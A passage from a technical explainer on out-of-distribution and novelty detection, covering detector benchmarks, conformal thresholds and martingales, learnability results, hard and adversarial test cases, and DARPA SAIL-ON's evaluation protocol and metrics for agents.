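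The argument is strongest for models with a fixed set of parameters. With a Gaussian process like the one SNGP approximates, uncertainty can stay high far from the training data, no matter how many familiar examples the model is trained on. The model still needs features that place novel inputs far from that data.

The benchmark in *probly* gives less extreme results. It computed each method's own epistemic score where one existed and reported these AUROCs, averaged over three runs.

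| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

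The ensemble beat the single network in every comparison, but by only 0.006 on near OOD images from ImageNet. Temperature scaling, which does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, did slightly better there. Dropout and SNGP mostly did worse than the single network. The credal wrapper, which uses the range of probabilities that ensemble members give each class, improved on the plain ensemble throughout. The measure of disagreement therefore matters too. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, which may have made the ensemble members more alike than usual.

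SNGP did poorly here but well in the tests of Wizgall and colleagues, which used tabular data instead of images. One of their experiments suggests that the kind of novelty matters too. They trained models on chemical measurements of white wine and used the estimates of epistemic uncertainty to detect red wine. SNGP reached an AUROC of 0.976 and an ensemble reached 0.968, but plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982, so the task needed little more than a distance measure.

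They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, though the red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements. SNGP fell to 0.547, close to chance, while the ensemble scored highest of the 17 methods at 0.666. A classifier trained on examples of both wines reached 0.954, so the measurements contained plenty of evidence not reflected in the epistemic estimates.

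## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Whichever score a detector uses, its designers can set the threshold without any novel data. They hold back some familiar inputs from training, compute the novelty score of each, and set the threshold so that only a small share of the scores, say 5%, exceed it. If later familiar inputs come from the same distribution, about 5% of them will cause false alarms. A threshold based on training inputs would be too low, because a network tends to give lower novelty scores to inputs it trained on.

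### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are novel. It catches 95% of the novel inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones. On average, it raises 9.5 real alarms and 499.5 false ones a day, so under 2% of its alarms are real. AUROC and FPR95 don't reveal this problem, because neither depends on how common novelty is. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% while the detector still caught 95% of the novel inputs. Raising the threshold that far usually makes the detector miss more novel inputs.

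False alarms accumulate over time. If an agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each episode, and the episodes are independent, its chance of having none in 40 episodes is 0.99^40, or 67%. SAIL-ON's evaluators counted a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reported novelty after they introduced it and not before. If they introduced novelty after episode 40, this agent would already have failed about a third of its trials. To have a 95% chance of no false alarms in 40 episodes, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per episode.

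### Conformal p-values

A threshold set on a small held-out sample can easily be off. Conformal p-values correct for the size of the sample, in five steps.

1. Train the detector on part of the familiar data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute the novelty scores S_1 to S_n of n other familiar inputs, called the calibration set.
3. Compute the score S of a new input, and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
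4. Calculate p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).
5. Raise an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the designer is willing to accept.

A small calibration set could combine the six familiar animals from the made-up table in the first section, which scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.55, with three more that scored 0.08, 0.12 and 0.22. The bus scored 0.60, higher than all nine, so its p-value is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. One calibration score is higher than the fox's 0.50, so its p-value is 0.2. Two are higher than the zebra's 0.25, so its p-value is 0.3. With α at 0.1, the detector flags the bus and misses the fox and the zebra.

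The guarantee holds because a familiar input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, its own and the nine from calibration. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the highest, the only rank that gives a p-value of 0.1. This is true of any scoring method, good or bad. The calibration set can't be too small, though, because nine inputs never give a p-value below 0.1, and an α of 1% requires at least 99.

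The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, so a designer's one calibration set may produce a false-alarm rate above α. With 99 calibration inputs and an α of 5%, the actual rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the adjustment can make the detector miss more outliers.

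Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that the p-values are independent. P-values from the same calibration set are slightly correlated, and this correlation has a larger effect in larger batches. If the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5%.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) recommends addressing the base-rate problem by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs. Given an acceptable false discovery rate α, it sorts the inputs' p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

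To flag ten inputs out of 10,000 with α at 10%, the tenth smallest p-value must be at most 10 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.0001. A p-value that small requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs and a score that ranks the novel inputs above all or nearly all of them. The procedure also needs the whole batch at once. Versions for streams of data are more conservative because they must test each input before the later ones arrive.

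### When the inputs come in sequence

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but an agent's observations usually aren't, because each one resembles the one before. If a vehicle enters a dark tunnel and one camera frame causes a false alarm, the next hundred frames probably will too. Some runs will then have many false alarms and others none, even if the false alarm rate averages 5% over many runs.

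Familiar conditions also drift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sensor mounting that vibrates more as it degrades. A threshold calibrated when the mounting was new would be too low. An agent that keeps learning can change its own scores even if the world stays the same. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions how useful the exchangeability assumption is when the scores come from the learner being monitored.

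If only the mix of familiar conditions has changed, a designer can give more weight to the calibration inputs that resemble current ones. For example, a designer can adapt a calibration set for evening use if it includes some pictures from dusk. But Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that weighting cannot correct for conditions missing from the calibration set, so it won't help at night if the set has no night pictures.

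One way to handle the correlation between steps is to give each episode a single score, such as the highest score at any step, and compare it with the scores of other episodes. Episodes that start independently are exchangeable as long as neither the agent nor the world changes. False alarms still accumulate over many episodes, but a conformal test martingale can limit this.

The martingale works like a series of bets that the p-values will be low. It starts with a capital of 1, and each new p-value multiplies the capital by

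ε · p^(ε−1).

With ε = 0.5, the factor is 2.5 for a p-value of 0.04, 1 for 0.25 and 0.5 for 1. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factor averages exactly 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the capital from fair bets has at most a 1/λ chance of ever reaching λ. An agent that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains. This limit covers the whole run, however long, whereas the agent in the earlier example had a 1% chance of a false alarm in every episode.

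The protection slows detection. A run of p-values of 0.04 takes the capital from 1 to over 100 in six episodes. But the capital tends to shrink during ordinary episodes, typically to about 0.0004 after 40 of them, and the same p-values would then need 14 episodes to bring it above 100. Hennhöfer and colleagues provide a version that keeps restarting the bets and reacts faster to late changes. They also caution that the bound doesn't automatically hold for p-values from one fixed calibration set. The standard version instead ranks each new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random.

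### Why familiar data cannot bound the misses

None of these guarantees covers novel inputs. Suppose the novelty score is a random number that has nothing to do with the input. Its p-values are still valid, so with α at 5% the detector raises false alarms on at most 5% of familiar inputs, but it also misses at least 95% of novel ones. A better score will catch more, but familiar data can't show how many. Whatever the threshold, the detector accepts some inputs, and it will miss any novelty that produces only those inputs.

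Martingales have the same weakness. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change in the data that leaves the p-values evenly spread, so no conformal test martingale can detect it. This can happen even if the score is the best possible for prediction given full knowledge of the distribution before the change.

A designer who wants to limit misses therefore has to assume something about what the novelty will be like. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied which assumptions are enough. In their setting, an algorithm trains on labelled samples from a familiar distribution, then receives test data that mix familiar and OOD inputs in an unknown proportion. It must classify the familiar inputs and assign every OOD input to one extra class.

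Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar samples, can get as close as desired to the lowest error possible for the chosen type of classifier. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration. They prove that if all pairs are allowed, no algorithm can do this for any type of classifier that can both accept and reject inputs.

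The obstacle is overlap between familiar and OOD inputs, which in the simplest case look identical. If a share π of the test inputs is OOD, accepting everything gives an error rate of π and rejecting everything gives 1 − π. The better choice depends on whether π is above one half, and the algorithm can't learn that from familiar data.

A second theorem shows that ruling out overlap may not be enough. It applies to classifiers with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) that can accept an unlimited number of different inputs as familiar. Neural networks of a fixed size generally fit this description when the inputs can take infinitely many values. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so choosing a threshold isn't the only difficulty.

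They also identify cases in which learning is possible. One is a finite set of possible inputs with no overlap and a large enough network. Digital images technically form a finite set, since each pixel has a finite number of values. But with a single familiar class, the type of classifier must be flexible enough to divide the inputs in almost any way, so this result has little bearing on practical networks. Learning is also possible with a finite number of possible familiar distributions if, for each one, a single classifier does nearly as well as possible both on the familiar data and on every OOD distribution that might come with it.

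The most intuitive condition is a gap, meaning that every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training input and reject everything else. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as more training data fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a gap is enough in general, although the number of samples required may depend on the familiar distribution. Sufficiently smooth distributions that don't overlap also work.

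Fang and colleagues show that without some such condition, a lack of overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even if the algorithm can use any classifier. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. The gap is itself an assumption about novelty that familiar data can't confirm. A gap is plausible between animals and house numbers but much less so between horses and zebras, and they warn that near-OOD detection may not be learnable.

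These theorems rule out a single algorithm that works for every kind of novelty, but they don't rule out a good detector for a particular kind. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties.

### Tuning on mock novelties

Designers often choose a detector's settings using mock novelties, inputs that stand in for the unknown ones. Early studies, including ODIN's, tuned detectors on the same out-of-distribution datasets they used for testing. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) proposed a more realistic test, with one such dataset for tuning and another for testing. In that test, the performance of existing methods quickly approached random guessing on realistic, high-dimensional images.

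Even when the tuning and test images are separate, the choice of mock novelty matters. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned the same detectors on random noise, on adversarially altered familiar images, and on held-out classes. For the held-out classes, they hid many random selections of known classes during training, much as Rudd and colleagues had done to choose a tail size. They compared the results with those from tuning on the TinyImageNet images in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. VRA and PLF, like ASH, reshape a network's features before scoring them.

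| Detector | Settings to tune | Noise | Altered images | Held-out classes | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.753 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.722 | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.897 |

The choice of mock novelty for tuning hardly affects the nearest-neighbour detector, but VRA scores 0.167 higher with the best choice than with the worst. The choice also changes the ranking, since PLF is far ahead of VRA after tuning on noise but slightly behind it after tuning on held-out classes.

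VRA and PLF do best when tuned on TinyImageNet, but one of the two test datasets behind these averages also comes from TinyImageNet. Although the classes differ, tuning on it exposes the detector to images similar to those in the test. Tuning on held-out classes avoids this and gives slightly lower, probably more realistic figures for these two detectors. Held-out classes are also biased, because they come from the same collection of pictures as the known classes and so mostly represent near OOD inputs. On ImageNet, PLF reached a far OOD AUROC of 0.919 with held-out classes and 0.953 with the benchmark's tuning images, which again came from the same source as one of the test sets.

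A threshold chosen to catch 95% of mock novelties has the same limitation, because the 95% applies only to novelties that resemble the mock ones. If the designer of a CartPole agent tunes its detector on stronger gravity and longer poles, the measured miss rate may be accurate for those changes but far below the true rate for a sideways force.

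## Testing the detector on hard cases

A good average score can hide near-total failure on particular inputs. *In or Out?* tested detectors on 64 classes that ImageNet does not contain, and the best on average was a vision transformer scored by Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, this detector missed most of the pictures in these five classes:

| Unknown class | Often mistaken for | Missed |
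|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Doughnut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

To find such gaps before an agent does, a designer has to test each kind of hard input separately.

### Near and far OOD

All five classes are near OOD, where most detectors do worst. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, each of the seven scores compared earlier had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.21 lower on near OOD than on far OOD. Newer scores improved mostly on far OOD. For example, ViM beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by 0.075 on far OOD but did 0.039 worse on near OOD.

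The pictures contain enough evidence to identify most of the fur seals, since a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of them correctly. But training does little to preserve features that a network's known classes don't require, as with the dogs mistaken for cats.

"Near" and "far" depend on the familiar data. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped datasets by measured distance, SVHN house numbers were at a middle distance from CIFAR photographs but far from TinyImageNet.

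Detectors can also miss inputs that a person would easily see are foreign. *In or Out?* includes 17 "unit tests" made of simple synthetic images, and counts a test as failed if the detector misses more than 10% of its images. ViM on the transformer missed every plain white image and 46% of plain grey ones. Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained ConvNeXt missed every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP on the same network caught them all. ViM and Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A covered or broken camera can produce images like these, so a robot's detector is well worth testing on them.

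### Objects unlike what the model attends to

In a well-known psychology experiment, people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later research found that people notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are watching. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in OOD detectors.

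In their main experiment, Anthony and colleagues used networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. The training photographs contained no ink marks, rulers or colour charts, and the detectors had to flag photographs that contained ink or a chart. They sorted the ink marks and charts by whether their colour was close to the reddish brown of the average lesion. Altogether, they tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks and three network designs.

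Most methods did worse when the colour differed from the lesion's. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. On the real ink and charts, AUROC fell by an average of 0.071 for methods that use the network's hidden layers and 0.015 for methods that use its output or last feature layer.

Photographs with black ink might differ from those with red ink in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally, and the drop remained for most methods. An experiment on chest X-rays gives better evidence that the model's task matters. The networks learned to recognize enlarged hearts, which look bright, and the novelty was a small square added to the image. AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% as the square went from bright to dark. When the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, AUROC instead fell by 4.28% as the square went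 from dark to bright.

The pale horse example from the section on scores suggests why. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary a lot, and colour differences between the ink marks tended to lie along such directions in the skin networks. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods. Anthony and colleagues found those directions using colour charts and tested the fix on ink. The fix therefore transferred from one object to another, but it still required examples of foreign objects. Randomly changing the colours of training images helped some methods and hurt others.

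The effect applies to small, hard-to-detect objects. The study left out charts that covered 10% or more of the image because detectors found them easily in any colour. Its industrial benchmarks included only 16 metal nuts and 18 pills with ink on them, so the large gaps on those benchmarks are uncertain. But objects that detectors miss can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Purple ink lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy by 20 points, and black ink lowered it by 9.

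### Familiar things that look different

A detector should also be tested on familiar objects in new lighting, through another camera or in another style. If the classifier still labels them correctly, an alarm is usually a nuisance, and the tester can count such alarms at the threshold the agent will use. A detector that raises them may even score better on tests with unknown classes, when the unknown images come from a different source and look different.

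In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) separated the two effects. They collected 31,807 images of 637 unknown classes from the same source as the familiar images, so that the classes would differ but the style mostly would not. For comparison, they used ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as drawings. They then grouped the images in both sets by visual distance from the familiar images, as measured by a separate network.

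Newer detectors such as energy and ViM reacted more strongly to a known class in a new style than to an unknown class at the same visual distance. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer but lowered the picture's familiarity rank under ViM by 38.4%. The detectors reacted strongly to style even when the underlying network was untrained. Such a network has learned nothing about any class, so the reaction can't be a sign that it recognizes new ones.

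Training on outliers can make a network worse at recognizing familiar classes when their appearance changes. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, its accuracy on such inputs fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to be uncertain about many inputs that an ordinary network would have classified correctly.

An operator also can't tell from a single score what to do. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that identifies architectural styles. In over four years of use, people sent it blurred and cropped photographs, pictures of things other than monuments, and monuments in styles it did not cover. A blurred photograph should be retaken, while an unsupported style might become a new class. The researchers therefore replaced the single score with a series of yes-or-no decisions. Even a designer who keeps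 one score should report test results separately for each of these kinds of input.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An attacker can try to fool a detector by making changes to an image that are too small to affect what a person sees. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and eight other datasets as the novel data. They altered familiar images to look novel to the detector, novel images to look familiar, or both. The table gives average AUROCs.

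| Detector | No changes | Familiar altered | Novel altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

An AUROC of zero means that the detector scored every altered novel image as more familiar than every altered familiar image. The detector that did best on unaltered images was among the worst on altered ones.

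*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduced ALOE, an earlier defence that includes altered familiar images and altered outliers in the network's training. The paper claimed improvements of up to 58.4% over previous methods. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made defences look stronger than they were, because the changes were very small or targeted the classifier instead of the detector.

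ATD, a defence developed by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, trains a separate network to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones, using altered images of both kinds. It recovers much of the lost performance, but it recovered less on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was 0.553 when both familiar and unfamiliar images were altered. These tests assume an attacker who knows the detector completely. When the team used changes designed to fool other detectors, ATD's AUROC stayed at 0.865 or above.

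A defence against one kind of change may not protect against another. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) cites evidence that models robust to noise-like changes can still fail on others. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) criticizes evaluations of leading detectors for still neglecting deliberate changes. Attackers don't always need technical skill. Some users of the architecture app triggered false detections by sending in misleading pictures with reflections or repetitive patterns.

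### Do the scores measure novelty at all?

Li and colleagues think these failures have a common cause that better scores cannot fix. They argue that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual for the training data, and a logit score measures the classifier's uncertainty about which known label applies. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, so a detector can still accept a zebra as a horse.

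Li and colleagues tested the argument about distance scores with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images. No real detector has such training data. On hard datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups, and they call the remaining error irreducible. It was still over 5% for their largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little strong, because a nonlinear method might do better.

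Much of the shortfall also comes from feature directions that don't help detect the novelty in question. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions most useful for a particular novel dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, and a designer who doesn't know what the novelty will be can't choose them in advance.

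Li and colleagues measured the FPR95 of logit scores with 14 ImageNet models. The average was over 60%, so most novel images were accepted as familiar. They also tested a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and it accepted over 92% of the examples from two other text datasets as familiar.

Adding an "unknown" class helped only when the unknown examples in training resembled those in the test. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown examples could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters, which looked more like the porcupines among its known classes.

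The argument also applies to density models, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel values have the same spread around 2. A perfect density model of the familiar data scores values as more novel the further they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring higher values as more novel gives 0.921. The density model does worse because it also treats very low values as novel, and in this example those are nearly always familiar.

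But if the novel values in the same example had been centred on −2, the density model would still have scored 0.855, while the rule that higher means more novel would have fallen to 0.079. A designer who doesn't know which way the values will shift therefore has good reason to choose the density model, which is less specialized.

More generally, an imperfect proxy can still be useful. Fang and colleagues' theorems imply that every detector relies on some assumption about novelty, so the practical question is how well a proxy works for the changes an agent is likely to meet. A detector with an FPR95 of 60% catches 40% of novel inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is far better than chance. That detection rate might be enough for an agent that encounters a lasting change many times, provided the misses don't all involve the same kind of novelty, as they did with the fur seals.

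Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that a proxy's success is partly predictable, because the ranking of scores correlated with the geometry of the network's features, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70. They also point out that Mahalanobis distance, once considered unstable on ImageNet, improved a great deal after researchers normalized the features. The problem in that case was the features rather than the use of distance.

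Measuring a classifier's uncertainty about its labels can help designers catch its mistakes, even if it is the wrong way to detect novelty. According to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, studies that score detectors on catching these mistakes have consistently found that no newer method beats maximum softmax probability (MSP). Li and colleagues have a strong case against treating uncertainty scores as general novelty detectors, but a weaker one against using them as one warning among several.

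### Test sets that contain known objects

Some apparent misses are errors in the test. *In or Out?* reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of 12 sets that researchers had used as unknown classes for ImageNet. The share that showed an ImageNet object ranged from 2.5% in a set of plants to 59.5% in a set of places. Sometimes the classes overlapped, as with "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". In other images the known object was incidental, such as a plate next to a table knife.

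These errors can penalize the better model. One picture of a flying fox, a bat that ImageNet does not include, has oranges in the background. The vision transformer recognized the oranges, so the benchmark counted a miss, but it counted a success for a weaker network that guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. Removing such images from a set of animal and plant species lowered the measured miss rate by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance.

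Vaze and colleagues' hard ImageNet test, described earlier, was 41.6% contaminated. A ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.728 on it. If the contaminated images scored like ordinary familiar ones, the AUROC on the rest would be about 0.89. That estimate is probably too high, since a known object in the background may not make the whole picture look familiar. Still, part of the gap between near and far OOD may come from contamination like this.

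One piece of Li and colleagues' evidence has the same weakness. They report that detectors did no better than chance on the "striped" class of a texture dataset. *In or Out?* notes that pictures in this class often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so accepting them as familiar would be correct. Li and colleagues' results on the manually cleaned ImageNet-OOD images are more convincing.

The opposite mistake is to label a class as unknown after training on it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this in a test on scanned documents that treated memos as novel even though the network had trained on them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, and rose to 0.911 after the network was retrained without memos. A below-chance score is therefore a reason to check the test before blaming the detector. Balachandran also looked for signs of the mistake in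 24 standard pairs of image datasets. Only one pair looked suspicious, which he attributes to that pair being unusually hard, so the mistake seems rare in the usual benchmarks.

Cleaner test sets now exist. *In or Out?* introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-checked images. Researchers still use both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, for example in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

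### Models that have already seen the unknown classes

CLIP's good results already raised the possibility that a pretrained model may have been trained on the supposedly unknown classes. Anthony and colleagues left out such models because the pretraining data probably included the public images they used for testing, or similar ones.

The evidence that such exposure inflates scores is mixed. In *In or Out?*, pretraining on ImageNet-21K clearly improved detection, but not noticeably more for classes in that collection than for other classes. The transformer that missed 98% of the fur seals, for example, had been pretrained on a collection with a fur seal class. It apparently lost the distinction, or stopped using it, when it learned ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

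Testers can check whether a class appears in ImageNet-21K because the dataset's class list is public. When a model was trained on undisclosed web data, they often can't tell whether a class is new to it, so a high score on public images is weak evidence that the detector will flag something nobody has photographed before.

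## Testing agents on changes their designers have not seen

People who build an agent usually also choose the changes they test it on. They could have prepared the agent for any change they can think of, so the results tend to be too favourable. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the call for proposals that started the program, lists this practice among the weaknesses of existing research. Holder and colleagues add that such tests often lead to over-engineered applications that fail in real use.

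### The procedure

SAIL-ON's evaluators used blind trials instead. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) sets out the seven-step protocol and tries it on Angry Birds. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) applies it to software that works out what a resident is doing, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door, light and temperature sensors.

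1. The designers train the agent on normal episodes only. If it had practised on the test changes, its score would say little about unfamiliar ones.
2. A separate team builds a novelty generator, software that alters the domain, and the program's firewall hides the alterations from the designers. DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that pick from a long list of prepared situations. It also required tests in several domains, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to one of them.
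3. Each trial begins with normal episodes and switches to episodes with one lasting change. The agent doesn't know when, so it can't simply time its alarm. A smart-home trial had 200 episodes of one day each, and the change came at a random point between days 30 and 50.
4. After every episode, the evaluators record the agent's task score and its estimated probability that the world has changed. The agent also supplies the threshold for an alarm. Unlike AUROC, the protocol therefore tests the threshold as well as the score.
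5. The baseline agent, which is strong but has no means of handling novelty, runs the same trials. Its results show how much the change itself helps or hurts performance.
6. The evaluators reset the agent after each trial, so it can't use what it learned about a change the next time it meets that change.
7. They repeat the trials with many changes, covering different types and difficulty levels, to reduce the effect of luck. Pinto and colleagues used 18 changes with 50 trials each. If an agent's true detection rate is 60%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 15 percentage points with ten trials and 7 with 50.

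For image and video agents, DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes a second condition in which the evaluators tell the agent where the change begins. An agent that does well only with this help has trouble noticing changes. An agent that does badly either way has some problem besides detection.

### The eight metrics

Suppose an agent runs ten trials. In two of them it raises a false alarm before the change, and in two it never raises an alarm. In the other six, it raises its first alarm after 2, 4, 4, 6, 10 and 10 changed episodes. The baseline agent wins 80% of its games before the change and a steady 40% after it. The agent being tested wins 60% of its games after the change, with 45% in the first tenth of the changed episodes and 70% in the last tenth.

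| Metric | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CDT (correctly detected trials) | Share of trials in which the agent reports novelty after the change and not before | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| FP (false positives) | Share of trials with at least one false alarm before the change | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| FN-CDT (false negatives in correctly detected trials) | Average number of changed episodes before the alarm, over correctly detected trials only | 36/6 = 6 |
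| ONRP (overall novelty reaction performance) | Agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's before it | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 |
| INRP (initial novelty reaction performance) | The same ratio for the first 10% of changed episodes | 0.45/0.80 = 0.56 |
| OPTI (overall performance task improvement) | Agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) = 0.60 |
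| IPTI (initial performance task improvement) | The same share for the first 10% of changed episodes | 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53 |
| APTI (asymptotic performance task improvement) | The same share for the last 10% of changed episodes | 0.70/(0.70 + 0.40) = 0.64 |

An ONRP of 1 means the agent performs as well after the change as the baseline did before it. An OPTI of 0.5 means the agent does no better than the baseline on the changed episodes.

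Holder and colleagues published these definitions in 2025, and earlier documents use different ones. Pinto and colleagues define the reaction metric as a share, 0.60/(0.60 + 0.80), which gives 0.43 instead of 0.75. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* defines APTI as a ratio, which would be 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. Readers comparing results across papers have to check which version each one used.

### Why accuracy, precision and recall don't work here

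Pinto and colleagues reject the alternative of counting how many individual episodes the agent correctly labels as normal or changed, because the result depends on how many episodes of each kind a trial contains. An agent that raises an alarm at the first episode and never stops has detected nothing. But in a trial with 10 normal episodes and 100 changed ones, its accuracy and precision (the share of its alarms that are real) are both 91%, and its recall (the share of changed episodes it flags) is 100%.

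Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on normal and changed episodes, gives 0.5 both to this agent and to one that never raises an alarm. Pinto and colleagues want both to score zero, as they do under CDT. Precision is undefined for an agent that never raises an alarm.

If an agent keeps reporting novelty after a false alarm, measures based on single episodes also penalize it more the earlier the false alarm came. Pinto and colleagues consider this unfair, since the agent can't know how many normal episodes remain. These measures also don't directly show how long the agent took to notice a change. Their Angry Birds trials, which used two agents, gave these results for five combinations of agent and change.

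| Agent and change | Accuracy | Recall | CDT | FP | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, change 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | – |
| B, change 8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 52.9 |
| A, change 18 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 31.6 |
| B, change 7 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 39.2 |
| A, change 15 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 8.8 |

Accuracy and recall are higher in the first row than in the second, even though agent A never detected change 1 correctly and agent B detected change 8 in more than half of its trials. The third and fourth rows have the same accuracy and recall but very different CDTs. In the last row, accuracy is 93% even though about one trial in six had false alarms.

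### How the metrics can mislead

The second row also shows a weakness of CDT, which counts a trial as a success even if the agent raises one alarm and then goes back to reporting a normal world. Agent B's recall of 0.04 over 100 changed levels means that it flagged about four levels per trial, or about seven in each trial with a detection. On average, 47 levels remained after its first alarm, so it must have reported a normal world for most of them. For agents that waver, Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter version of CDT that requires the alarm to stay on until the trial ends.

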